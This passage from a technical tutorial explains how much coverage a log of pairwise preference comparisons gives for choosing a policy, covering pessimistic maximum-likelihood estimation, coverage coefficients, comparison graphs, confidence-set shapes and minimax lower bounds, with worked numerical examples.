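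As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the feature vector that occurs most often in the data. With many prompts, the average features of an actual policy are safer. Suppose one feature is prompt length. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it is zero in all logged differences. If v is a policy's average over the same prompts, prompt length cancels in x̄. If v comes from a single common record whose prompt is 8 words long, while prompts average 20 words, a difference of 12 remains in a direction the log doesn't cover. This adds the same huge amount, 144/λ, to every policy's squared coefficient. After the square root, good and bad policies have nearly equal coefficients, so subtracting a penalty based on them barely changes the policies' ranking.

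### The comparison graph

The simplest case has one prompt and no shared features, so each answer has its own weight. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat such a log as a graph. Each answer is a node, and an edge joins two answers if raters compared them, with a weight equal to that pair's share of all comparisons. Σ is then the Laplacian matrix of the graph. Its diagonal entry for an answer is the share of comparisons that include the answer, and its entry for two different answers is minus the share that compare them. For any vector Δ of errors in the rewards,

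‖Δ‖²\_Σ = sum over compared pairs {i, j} of (share of {i, j}) × (Δᵢ − Δⱼ)²

If all the errors are equal, the sum is zero, because no comparison can detect a shift of every reward by the same amount. A graph in two separate pieces has a second undetectable shift. Suppose raters compared blotting against bleach, and baking soda against white wine, but never an answer from one pair against an answer from the other. Raising the rewards of baking soda and white wine by 5 doesn't change the probability of any comparison in the log, so the log can't be used to rank blotting against baking soda. Requiring the weights to sum to zero doesn't help, because the learner can still raise the weights of one pair and lower those of the other by the same amount. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a connected graph throughout.

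In a connected graph, a chain of comparisons links any two answers, even if no rater saw them together. This relies on each answer having a single reward. If preferences can run in cycles, the comparisons along a chain may not show how the answers at its ends compare. The linear coefficient measures how much precision is lost by comparing two answers indirectly. With λ = 0, the squared coefficient between two answers equals the electrical resistance between them in a network where each edge is a wire whose conductance is its share of the comparisons. If half the comparisons are blotting against bleach and half are bleach against soda, each wire has resistance 2. The resistance between blotting and soda is then 4, so the coefficient is 2. If only 1% of comparisons connect two groups of answers, the coefficient between answers in different groups is at least 10.

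The shape of the graph matters even when every answer appears about equally often. For ten answers, the values are:

| Pattern of comparisons | Second-smallest eigenvalue of Σ | Largest coefficient between two answers | Comparisons needed for that pair, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | 0.222 | 3.0 | 1 |
| One answer against each of the others | 0.111 | 4.2 | 2 |
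| A chain, each answer against the next | 0.011 | 9.0 | 9 |

Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared error on the compared gaps is at most of order d/n for any connected graph. Their bound on the squared error of the rewards themselves is d/n divided by the second-smallest eigenvalue, so the bound for the chain is about 20 times the bound for the first pattern.

When prompts share no features, each prompt has its own graph. The company never has to rank an answer about wine against an answer about tax, so only the graph within each prompt has to be connected.

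### A coefficient for any class of rewards

The linear coefficient needs a feature vector for every answer. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient for any class of reward functions. They write it for whole trajectories, where covering each step separately is not enough. For single responses, let β be the baseline policy, and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the logging policies that produced the two responses in each record, independently given the context. For a candidate reward function r, define

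N(r) = E over s∼ρ, a∼π, b∼β of [ (r\*(s,a) − r\*(s,b)) − (r(s,a) − r(s,b)) ]

D(r)² = E over s∼ρ, a₀∼μ₀, a₁∼μ₁ of [ ( (r\*(s,a₀) − r\*(s,a₁)) − (r(s,a₀) − r(s,a₁)) )² ]

C(π) = the larger of 0 and the supremum of N(r)/D(r) over all r in the class

N(r) is the amount by which r understates the true advantage of π over the baseline. D(r) is the root-mean-square error of r on the kind of pairs that raters compared. A large ratio means that r fits the log well but badly undervalues π. The supremum gives the worst case over such reward functions. The zero is included because only understatement can make a pessimistic learner pass over a good policy.

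The coefficient has three useful properties.

If the baseline is μ₁, C(π) is at most the square root of the largest density ratio π(a|s)/μ₀(a|s). This is because the average error in N(r) is at most the root-mean-square error over the same pairs, and drawing the first response from μ₀ instead of π can shrink the mean square by at most a factor of that largest ratio. If μ₀ gives each of the comparator's answers at least 4% of the time, the ratio is at most 25 and C(π) is at most 5. The bound is tight when the class contains every possible reward function, but a restricted class can have a much smaller coefficient.

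**Linear rewards.** When rewards are linear and the average in D(r) is taken over the actual log, C(π) is at most the linear coefficient at λ = 0, by the Cauchy–Schwarz step above. The two are equal if the class contains weights that differ slightly from θ\* in every direction. The linear coefficient is also more practical because it doesn't depend on the unknown r\*, which generally prevents a learner from computing C(π).

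If the comparator π is the baseline, a and b have the same distribution, so N(r) is zero for every r and C(π) is zero. Zhan and colleagues bound the loss against a comparator by a multiple of its coefficient, so here the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline. This is because the baseline's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, which makes its lower confidence bound zero. The learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound, so that bound can't be negative. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the learned policy's true advantage over the baseline isn't negative either.

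This last guarantee holds for a log of any size, but it doesn't ensure improvement over the baseline, which the learner may simply return when there are very few comparisons. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the logging policies as the baseline, so that the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data. If the learner estimates the baseline's value from the logged responses, the bound has an additional error term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). The guarantee doesn't apply when the vector v isn't the average feature vector of any available policy.

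Density ratios are a poor guide for language models because two models can word the same advice differently and assign very different probabilities to any exact text. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, instead compare the covariance of each policy's response features, computed around that policy's own average in each context. Coverage is the smallest number C for which the target policy's covariance is at most C times the logging policy's. This number never exceeds the largest density ratio and may be far smaller. It suits policies that vary their responses, but a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt has no spread, so its coverage number is zero even if the log contains nothing like that answer.

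### One policy or all of them

The only coefficient in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for the pessimistic learner is the comparator's, and the comparator can be any policy. This is called single-policy coverage. The company's log has no information about cleaners, but the guarantee still applies in full to a policy that improves only safety, whose coefficient is about 1.

A greedy learner needs much more coverage, because any policy with a poorly estimated value might look best. For linear rewards, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ measures how well the log covers all policies, since no policy's coefficient exceeds the length of x̄ divided by the square root of that eigenvalue. In the company's log, this eigenvalue is zero. Covering only the best policy isn't enough for a greedy learner. In the four-answer problem from Zhu and colleagues, the greedy choice keeps losing even though the best answer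 has a bounded coefficient.

Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a greedy learner that sees comparisons of single actions, but it assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. It also needs broader data, with one logging policy covering the optimal policy's actions and the other covering all actions. The guarantee worsens with the factor 1/(A·p), where A is the number of actions and p is the second logging policy's smallest probability for any action. With four answers chosen equally often, the factor is 1. If one of the four appears once in a thousand draws, the factor is 250. Zhan and colleagues call the requirement mild because whoever collects the data can choose the second logging policy, but a learner given a finished log cannot.

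### Averages over prompts

The linear coefficient averages features over prompts before taking the norm, so differences on some prompts can cancel differences on others. Suppose half the prompts are about stains and half are about tax, and a policy's answers are one unit longer than the baseline's on stains and one unit shorter on tax. The average length difference is zero, so length adds nothing to the policy's coefficient, even though only ten logged comparisons measure the length weight.

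This is correct for the average reward. If the estimated length weight is too high by 0.5, the learner overrates the stain answers by 0.5 and underrates the tax answers by 0.5, and the errors cancel. But the estimate for each prompt is wrong, and the cancellation depends on the mix of prompts. If the share of prompts about stains rises to 80%, the average length difference becomes 0.6, and the coefficient rises from 0 to 6.

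A stricter standard takes the norm for each prompt separately and then averages the norms. The result is never smaller than the norm of the averaged features, and it can be much larger. Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts with two answers each, no shared features, and comparisons spread evenly. For a policy that differs from the baseline on every prompt, the coefficient is 1 if features are averaged first and 10 under the stricter standard. Averaging features first therefore gives a better guarantee, but the learner has to choose its answers to all prompts together and know how common each prompt will be.

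### Checks to run on a log

The three checks below use only the contexts, the compared responses and the candidate policies, so the company can run them before paying any raters.

If prompts repeat and answers come from a fixed list, one pass through the log is enough to check whether each prompt's graph is connected, by counting its components. If a graph has two or more components, shifting all the scores in one relative to another doesn't change the likelihood. The fitted gap between answers in different components then depends only on the optimiser's starting point or a regularisation term, and it can change from one run to the next. If only a handful of records connect two groups of answers, the graph passes this check but the coefficient is large.

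With features, the eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues are the combinations of features that the comparisons vary least. A zero eigenvalue for prompt length is harmless because no policy can change the prompt, but a zero eigenvalue for mentions of a cleaner is a gap in the log's coverage. The check also has to account for the number of records. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that is essentially nΣ to judge whether a user's data is sufficient. If the company drops the cleaner feature, that eigenvalue is 10, because only 10 of the log's 1,000 records vary length. Unlike the coefficient at λ = 0, eigenvalues also depend on units, so measuring length in characters instead of words can make a poorly covered direction look well covered.

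**Coefficients of candidate policies.** Run each candidate on a sample of prompts, average the feature differences from the baseline, and compute the coefficient at several values of λ. For the company's log, three candidates give:

| Change from the baseline | x̄ (safety, length, cleaner) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safer and shorter | (1, −1, 0) | 7.1 | 10 | 10 |
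| Safer, mentions a cleaner in half the answers | (1, 0, 0.5) | 5.1 | 50 | 500 |

Smaller values of λ are needed to tell the two policies apart, because at λ = 0.01 the policy that mentions cleaners looks better covered than the one that shortens answers. As λ falls, the second row levels off at 10, so more records of the same kind would eventually be enough. The third row grows tenfold each time λ falls by a factor of 100, a sign that the log doesn't cover that direction. In Zhu and colleagues' recommended setting, λ shrinks like 1/n, and the third row's growth cancels the √λ shrinkage in the error bound, so the bound for that policy never improves, however long the log becomes.

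The quality of the features limits these checks. If no feature records whether an answer is polite, we can't use the coefficient to detect a rude policy.

### Choosing comparisons that cover more

The designer of a log can avoid most of these failures before collection starts. Kim and colleagues adapt G-optimal design, a classical method from the design of experiments, to preferences. For each prompt, they find a probability distribution over responses under which no response deviates far from the average, relative to the distribution's own spread. A second optimisation decides how often to use each prompt. If the designer draws both responses of each pair from this design and uses the design's own distribution over responses as the baseline, the coefficient is, on average, at most d/√2 for every policy. With the company's three features, that limit is about 2.1, whereas its present log gives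 no finite limit. The method solves an optimisation problem for every prompt, which takes a lot of computation when there are many prompts. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompts could lower the guarantee's dependence on d.

If a log already exists and the budget allows a few more comparisons, the learner can look for the context and pair of responses with the largest value of

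‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₂))‖

and send that pair to a rater. Zhu and colleagues suggest this rule for learning online, and Liu and colleagues use it to repair an offline log. They prove that if the weakness lies in only k directions, N added comparisons raise the smallest eigenvalue of nΣ by at least N/k, rounded down. The proof assumes that the learner can find a pair of responses with any feature difference of length up to 1. In the company's case, ten added pairs that differ only in whether they mention a cleaner would raise the smallest eigenvalue from 0 to 10. Ten more pairs of the old kind would leave it at 0.

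Liu and colleagues tested the rule on human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. They started with 20% of the data and added 500 comparisons. The final suboptimality was 57.5% lower than with randomly chosen additions, and 87.6% lower than with a method that chose its own comparisons but had no log to start from. On synthetic data, the reductions were 18.0% and 58.7%. Nobody knows the true best policy for the Reddit data, so they measured suboptimality against a policy fitted to the full dataset, which makes the Reddit figures less certain than the synthetic ones.

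Liu and colleagues also pool the logs of users with similar preferences, which can fill gaps without new comparisons but introduces bias if the users disagree. When they have only the offline log, they choose the policy pessimistically. After adding comparisons in the directions the log covers poorly, they drop the pessimism penalty and pick the response with the highest estimated reward.

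## Choosing the policy with the best lower confidence bound

Once the company has estimated the weights and worked out how well its log covers each candidate policy, it can choose a policy using Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic MLE (maximum likelihood estimation) algorithm. The algorithm scores each policy by its estimated advantage over the baseline minus a penalty for poor coverage, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

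### The algorithm

The learner starts with the estimate θ̂, the difference covariance Σ, the regularisation λ, the baseline vector v, the distribution ρ of prompts and a radius f. For f, Zhu and colleagues use the right-hand side of their lemma on the estimation error. As before, x̄(π) is the average feature difference between a policy π and the baseline. Write κ(π) for the linear coverage coefficient ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) x̄(π)‖. The algorithm has three steps:

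1. Form the confidence set, which contains every allowed θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖\_{Σ+λI} ≤ f. This is an ellipsoid around θ̂.
2. For each policy, find the smallest value of ⟨θ, x̄(π)⟩ over the set. This is the lower confidence bound Ĵ(π).
3. Return the policy π̂ with the largest Ĵ(π).

The learner doesn't have to search the ellipsoid, because the minimum has a closed form. Every θ in the ellipsoid equals θ̂ + (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) u for some vector u of length at most f, so

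⟨θ, x̄(π)⟩ = ⟨θ̂, x̄(π)⟩ + ⟨u, (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) x̄(π)⟩

The last term is smallest when u has length f and points in exactly the opposite direction to the vector beside it. This gives

Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, x̄(π)⟩ − f κ(π)

Suppose the company's estimated weights are 0.8 for safety, −0.3 for length and 0.8 for mentioning a cleaner. The log has no information about cleaners, so that last 0.8 is just where the optimiser happened to start. (The company doesn't require its weights to sum to zero, since that rule is meant for the case where each answer has its own weight.) With f = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the scores are:

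| Change from the baseline | Estimated advantage | κ(π) | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Safer and shorter | 1.1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Safer, mentions a cleaner in half the answers | 1.2 | 50 | −3.80 |

A greedy learner would choose the policy that mentions cleaners, while the pessimistic learner would choose the one that is only safer. With about nine times as many comparisons of the same kind, the radius would fall to 0.033 and the shorter answers would tie.

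Each policy has its minimum at a different θ. The bound for shorter answers uses a θ that gives brevity the lowest value consistent with the log, while the bound for mentioning cleaners uses one in which raters strongly dislike such mentions. The closed form also ignores the limit B on the length of θ, so its result can be lower than the true minimum over the allowed weights, but it is still a valid lower bound.

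### Searching over all policies

A table works for four candidate policies, but 100 prompts with two possible answers each give 2¹⁰⁰ policies. The learner also can't treat the prompts separately, because κ(π) depends on all of them together.

The search is easier if policies may choose answers at random. The averages x̄(π) then form a convex set, and Ĵ is a concave function of x̄, so any local maximum over this set is a global maximum. The gradient of Ĵ with respect to x̄ is the policy's worst-case θ. Each gradient step improves the policy under the plausible reward function that currently gives it the lowest value, and the next step starts by finding the new worst case. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024), which applies a penalty of this type after compressing the features, notes that gradient methods can find the policy if it has adjustable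 parameters. When those parameters belong to a neural network, the objective is generally not concave in them, and the search may stop at a worse policy.

Choosing at random can also raise the lower bound. Suppose two answers each have an estimated advantage of 1 and a penalty of 1, and their uncertainties lie in perpendicular directions. Always giving the same answer has a lower bound of 0. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a lower bound of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, because no θ in the ellipsoid is the worst case for both answers at once.

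### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the loss for any λ > 0 and any baseline vector v. With probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2 f κ(π\*)

The 2 is missing from the printed theorem, but it appears at the end of the proof and in the version of the theorem in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

Let J(π) = ⟨θ\*, x̄(π)⟩ be the true advantage of π over the baseline. The baseline cancels when we subtract one policy's advantage from another's, so the suboptimality is J(π\*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the lower bounds splits it into three terms:

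J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [ J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) ] + [ Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ]

- Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ has the largest lower bound.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is the amount by which the learner overrates its own choice. If θ\* is in the confidence set, this is also at most zero, since a minimum over the set can't exceed the value at θ\*.
- J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*) is the amount by which the learner underrates the comparator. It equals ⟨θ\* − θ̂, x̄(π\*)⟩ + f κ(π\*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimation error is at most f κ(π\*), so the total is at most 2 f κ(π\*).

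Pessimism removes the error from overrating the chosen policy. A greedy learner, which scores policies by ⟨θ̂, x̄(π)⟩, underrates the comparator by at most f κ(π\*), half the pessimistic learner's bound. But it can overrate its own choice by as much as f κ(π̂), and nothing keeps κ(π̂) small. For the policy that mentions cleaners, f κ(π̂) is 5. This is the spurious correlation between choice and error that Jin and colleagues describe.

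The proof never uses the fact that π\* is optimal. It works for any policy in the set that the learner searched, so

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2 f κ(π) for every such π

The guarantee holds for all comparators at once, with the same error probability δ, because it depends only on θ\* being in the confidence set. In the company's case, the chosen policy is at most 0.2 worse than the best policy whose coefficient is 1, and at most 2 worse than the best whose coefficient is 10. If the search stops at a policy whose lower bound is within ε of the maximum, the loss increases by at most ε.

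### Four responses and one misleading comparison

Zhu and colleagues show the greedy choice failing at every log size on a problem with one prompt, four responses, and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons in the log, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, one is between responses 2 and 3, and none includes response 4, which is the best.

With n = 10,000, response 1 wins about 52.5% of its 9,999 comparisons with response 2, so the estimate of the second weight is about 0.10. The estimate of the first weight depends entirely on the comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better by 1, but response 2 wins with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. If response 2 wins, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight until θ reaches its maximum length, B = 2. The estimate of θ is then about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46).

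For illustration, we set the radius to 3/√n = 0.03 and use response 3 as the baseline. The third feature is zero for every response and is included only to let the weights sum to zero, so we can drop it from Σ and set λ = 0. Σ then has diagonal entries 0.0001 and 0.9999.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | κ | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −1.54 |
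| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.07 |

The greedy learner chooses response 1 and loses 1.0. The pessimistic learner chooses response 4 even though no rater saw it. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, and so do responses 4 and 3. Under a linear reward, thousands of comparisons between responses 1 and 2 therefore also measure the reward gap between responses 4 and 3.

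More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help the greedy learner, because they affect only the second weight. Even with a million records, the first weight depends on a single comparison, which is misleading 27% of the time. The pessimistic penalty for response 2 also stays at 3 at every log size, because κ is √n and the radius is 3/√n. For response 4, the penalty shrinks like 3/√n. A few comparisons between responses 2 and 3 would help much more. Response 2 would win the majority with probability 0.18 in three comparisons and 0.07 in nine.

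The result in this example depends on the radius. With a radius of 1/√n, the penalty on response 1 would be only 1, and the pessimistic learner would make the same mistake as the greedy one. The lemma's radius, with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, is about 700/√n. With that radius, the learner would usually stay with response 3, losing 0.1, until the log held about 50 million comparisons.

### How small a log the result covers

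Zhu and colleagues state in Theorem 3.9 that the greedy learner loses at least 0.1 on average for any n above 1, but their proof covers only n above 500. For those n, there is at least a one-half probability that response 2 wins more than 45% of its comparisons with response 1, which keeps the estimated second weight below 0.5. They multiply one half by the 0.26 probability of a misleading comparison and the loss of 1, which gives 0.13.

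The claim also holds for smaller logs. Responses 1 and 4 differ only in their first feature, as do responses 2 and 3, so the greedy learner chooses response 1 or 2 whenever the estimated first weight is positive. If the one comparison is misleading, that weight is positive unless response 1 beats response 2 so often, for example six times out of six, that a large second weight uses up the allowed length of θ. The probability of this exception is at most about 2%, so the average greedy loss is at least 0.26 for every n above 1.

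Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example 100 times for each n, with n ranging from 10 to 500. As n grew, the error ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖\_Σ shrank and the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero, but the greedy policy remained poor. Both learners used the same θ̂, so the difference in performance came entirely from how they chose the policy.

The error can shrink while the policy stays bad because the norm almost ignores the direction that matters for the policy. At n = 10,000, a misleading comparison makes the first weight wrong by 2.36 but adds only 2.36/√n, or about 0.024, to the error.

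The simulation confirms the theory on a problem designed to make the greedy learner fail, so we can't infer from it how often real logs have this structure. In this range, the pessimistic learner gains mostly by avoiding responses 1 and 2, and much less by finding response 4. With a radius of 3/√n, its average loss at n = 500 would be about 0.07, because it would still choose response 3 about two times in three, compared with a loss of about 0.28 for the greedy learner.

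### The baseline can decide the outcome

The theorem holds for any v, but the choice of v can change which policy the learner chooses. The calculation above used response 3 as the baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. That would make response 2 the baseline, because it appears in every record. With this baseline, the lower bounds for responses 1 to 4 are 0.07, 0, −4.36 and −4.26. The pessimistic learner now chooses response 1 and loses 1.0, even when the comparison between responses 2 and 3 favors the better response.

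This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the loss is at most 6, because the coefficient of response 4 relative to response 2 is 100. In the log, response 1 ranks above response 2 and response 4 ranks above response 3, but only one comparison connects the two pairs. At this radius, that is too little evidence to choose a response outside the baseline's pair.

The next table shows the average losses at n = 10,000 for the original problem and for one with true weights (1, 0.1, −1.1), where response 1 is best.

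| True first weight | Greedy | Pessimistic, baseline is response 3 | Pessimistic, baseline is response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0 |

If both problems are equally likely, the greedy learner does better on average than either pessimistic one, because one comparison is weak evidence but better than none. Pessimism protects against doing worse than the baseline, so it is useful when there is some reason outside the log to trust the baseline. Xiong and colleagues note that the baseline is typically the model before preference training, which then has a value of zero. For the company, the assistant it already runs would be a sensible baseline.

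### Choosing λ

A larger λ makes every coefficient smaller but also widens the radius, and the guarantee fails if a learner changes one without the other. The table repeats the example with response 3 as the baseline and with a misleading comparison. The radius is √(0.03² + λB²) in every row except the last.

| λ | Radius | Lower bound, response 1 | Lower bound, response 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
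| 0 | 0.030 | −1.54 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 0.000225 | 0.042 | −0.89 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.202 | −0.56 | −0.10 | 3 |
| 0.01, radius not adjusted | 0.030 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 1 |

The second row uses the setting that Zhu and colleagues recommend when Σ is not invertible. In the third row, λ is too large. The result is still safe, but the wider radius hides the advantage of response 4. The last row shows the dangerous mistake, which is to increase λ without widening the radius. The coefficient of response 1 falls from 100 to 10, and the penalty is then too small to stop the learner from choosing it.

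### Penalising the average or each context

The algorithm penalises a policy once, for its average features. The alternative is to penalise each answer separately. In each context s, the learner chooses the answer a that maximises

⟨θ̂, φ(s,a)⟩ − f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(s,a) − v)‖

Jin and colleagues proposed this kind of rule for logs of scores, and Xiong and colleagues analyse both versions for comparisons. If we leave out the additional penalty they use for departing from a reference policy, the two bounds on the loss are

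- average penalty: 2 f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) E[φ(s, π(s)) − v]‖
- penalty in each context: 2 f E ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(s, π(s)) − v)‖

The per-context bound is the looser one, because it uses the stricter, prompt-by-prompt measure of coverage.

The per-context rule and the averaged rule can choose different policies. In the earlier log, there are 100 equally common prompts with two answers each, evenly spread comparisons and no shared features. Suppose f is 0.05, the baseline always gives one of the two answers, and the other answer has an estimated advantage of 0.3 on every prompt. For a single prompt, the coefficient is 10, so the penalty is 0.5. This is larger than the estimated advantage, so the per-context rule keeps the baseline's answer everywhere. For the policy that switches on every prompt, the averaged coefficient is 1 and the penalty is 0.05. Its lower bound is 0.25, so the averaged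 rule switches.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) explains the gap by rewriting the per-context rule as a search over a larger confidence set, in which each context can have its own worst-case θ. In the example, the ellipsoid allows an error of 0.5 on one prompt or 0.05 on all 100. It does not allow an error of 0.5 on all 100 at once, which is what the per-context rule assumes.

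The per-context rule has practical advantages, though. The learner can handle each prompt separately. Li, Ma and Srebro note that the guarantee holds for every distribution of test prompts, whereas the averaged rule's guarantee holds for a fixed distribution. Xiong and colleagues consider ease of computation the main advantage. The penalised reward is an ordinary reward for each prompt and answer, so an engineer can pass it directly to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models.

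A single baseline vector v works less well with the per-context rule. Suppose prompt length is a feature and prompts average 20 words. Length cancels from the average penalty, but in the per-context penalty an 8-word prompt still differs from v by 12 in an uncovered direction. At f = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, this difference alone gives every answer to that prompt a penalty of 120. Penalties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the extra penalty for mentioning a cleaner shrinks from the intended 9.9 to about 0.4, and the rule behaves almost like the greedy one.

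The per-context rule also lacks the averaged rule's guarantee of doing at least as well as the baseline policy. With a fixed v, it penalises even the baseline's own answers, so the argument for that guarantee fails.

If the baseline gives one fixed answer per prompt, replacing v with the features of its answer to the same prompt solves both problems. Prompt length then cancels exactly, and the baseline's answer has a penalty of zero. Any answer that replaces it must have a lower bound of at least zero, so if θ\* is in the confidence set, the new answer is at least as good as the baseline's on that prompt.

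### A box instead of an ellipsoid

Part of the gap between the two rules comes from the shape of the confidence set. An ellipsoid limits the total error over all directions, so its radius has to grow with √d. When the learner asks about a single direction, such as one prompt out of 100, the ellipsoid allows the entire error to fall there. Li, Ma and Srebro replace it with a box that limits each coordinate of Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ̂) separately. The penalty then uses the sum of the absolute entries of Σ^(−1/2) x̄(π) instead of the vector's length. Their bounds for the two shapes, for logs of scores and without a baseline, are

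- ellipsoid: √(8d log(d/δ)/n) × the length of Σ^(−1/2) x̄(π\*)
- box: √(8 log(d/δ)/n) × the sum of the absolute entries of Σ^(−1/2) x̄(π\*)

The absolute values of a vector's d entries sum to at most √d times its length, so the box's bound is never the worse of the two. With 100 features, the box's bound is ten times smaller if all the uncertainty is in one coordinate, and the two bounds are equal if the uncertainty is spread evenly.

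When every prompt-answer pair has its own feature, the box penalty splits into separate terms for each prompt and becomes the count-based rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues. In the example with 100 prompts, the penalty for each prompt would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05, or to somewhat more than 0.05 if the ellipsoid's radius has no log d factor. The learner could then choose an answer for each prompt separately and still accept the answers with an estimated advantage of 0.3.

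Li, Ma and Srebro compared the two shapes in simulations with 100 features and a single context, averaging over 100 trials. Some problems were easy for the box rule but not for the ellipsoid rule, because the true weights lined up with the coordinate axes. Rotating the features leaves the ellipsoid's penalty unchanged but can change the box's by a factor of up to √d, and it isn't obvious which axes to use for features taken from a neural network. The proofs also assume scores fitted by least squares, so using a box with comparisons would require a separate error bound for each coordinate of the maximum likelihood estimate.

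## How many comparisons any method needs

The pessimistic learner's guaranteed loss shrinks like 1/√n. A minimax lower bound limits how much any other method could improve on this with the same kind of log. If the bound for a class of problems is 0.01, then for every method there is some problem in the class on which it loses at least 0.01 on average. A method can still lose less than that on a particular problem. For example, a learner that always recommends blotting loses nothing wherever blotting is best.

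### Two problems that one log can't separate

Suppose a log holds 10,000 comparisons between blotting and baking soda. In problem A, blotting is better by 0.01, and in problem B, baking soda is better by 0.01. Blotting wins 5,025 comparisons on average in problem A and 4,975 in problem B, but chance moves the count by about 50 either way. Choosing whichever answer won more often is wrong about 31% of the time in both problems. Any rule that is wrong less often in A is wrong more often in B, so every method loses at least 0.31 × 0.01, or about 0.003, on average in one of the two.

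The learner's expected loss depends on the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.001, mistakes would be common, but each would lose little. With a gap of 0.1, blotting would win about 5,250 or 4,750 times, depending on whether it was better or worse, and the learner would almost never choose wrongly. The expected loss is greatest for gaps in between, near 1/√n, where the learner still can't reliably tell from the log which option is better.

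### The lower bound for a covered policy

Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues applies this idea to many contexts at once. It covers problems in which the best policy has a linear coverage coefficient of at most Λ, measured with a baseline vector of zero. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and a long enough log, there are features for which every method loses at least

C · Λ · √(d/n)

on some problem in the class, where C is a constant.

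The proof uses S = d/3 equally common contexts with three responses each. Response 3 has a reward of zero and serves as the baseline, and raters compare the other two only with it. Each context comes in one of two versions, which differ only in the reward of response 1:

| Response | Share of the context's comparisons | Reward, first version | Reward, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/Λ² | 1/d | 1/d + 2g |
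| 2 | 1 − 2/Λ² | 1/d + g | 1/d + g |
| 3 | in every comparison | 0 | 0 |

Response 2 is best by g in the first version, and response 1 is best by g in the second. Each context can independently be in either version, which gives 2^S problems. The best policy's squared coefficient is Λ²/2 if response 1 is best in every context and at most 2 if response 2 is, so all the problems belong to the class.

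Assouad's lemma reduces the 2^S problems to S separate choices between two versions, one for each context. Whatever the learner picks in a context, its losses in the two versions add up to at least g. Its loss there, averaged over the two versions, is therefore at least (g/2)(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the logs that the two versions produce. 1 − TV is the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities when guessing the version from the log.

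**Measuring the evidence.** The log contains 2n/(SΛ²) comparisons of response 1 in each context, and its reward differs by 2g between the versions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison adds at most (2g)²/8 = g²/2 to the KL divergence, a measure of how much evidence the log gives for one version over the other. The total is at most ng²/(SΛ²). The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns a limit on this divergence into a limit on how well any test can work: 1 − TV is at least half of exp(−KL). So

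loss ≥ (g/4) · exp( −ng²/(SΛ²) )

**Choosing the gap.** Setting g = Λ√(S/n) makes the exponent −1. The loss is then at least g/(4e), or about 0.053 · Λ√(d/n).

With 30 features, Λ = 10 and a million comparisons, each of the ten contexts has 100,000 comparisons, but only 2,000 of those involve response 1. The gap g is 0.032, while the standard error of response 1's estimated reward is 0.045. Even a learner that knows the two possible versions of each context picks the wrong response about 24% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.008. The theorem's argument guarantees a loss of at least 0.003.

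If Λ doubles, the log has to be four times as long to allow the same loss, and if the number of features d doubles, it has to be twice as long. The pessimistic learner's upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, so no method can improve on those rates across the whole class. Some problems in the class are much easier, including some in which the best policy has a coefficient of exactly Λ.

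### Where the upper and lower bounds differ

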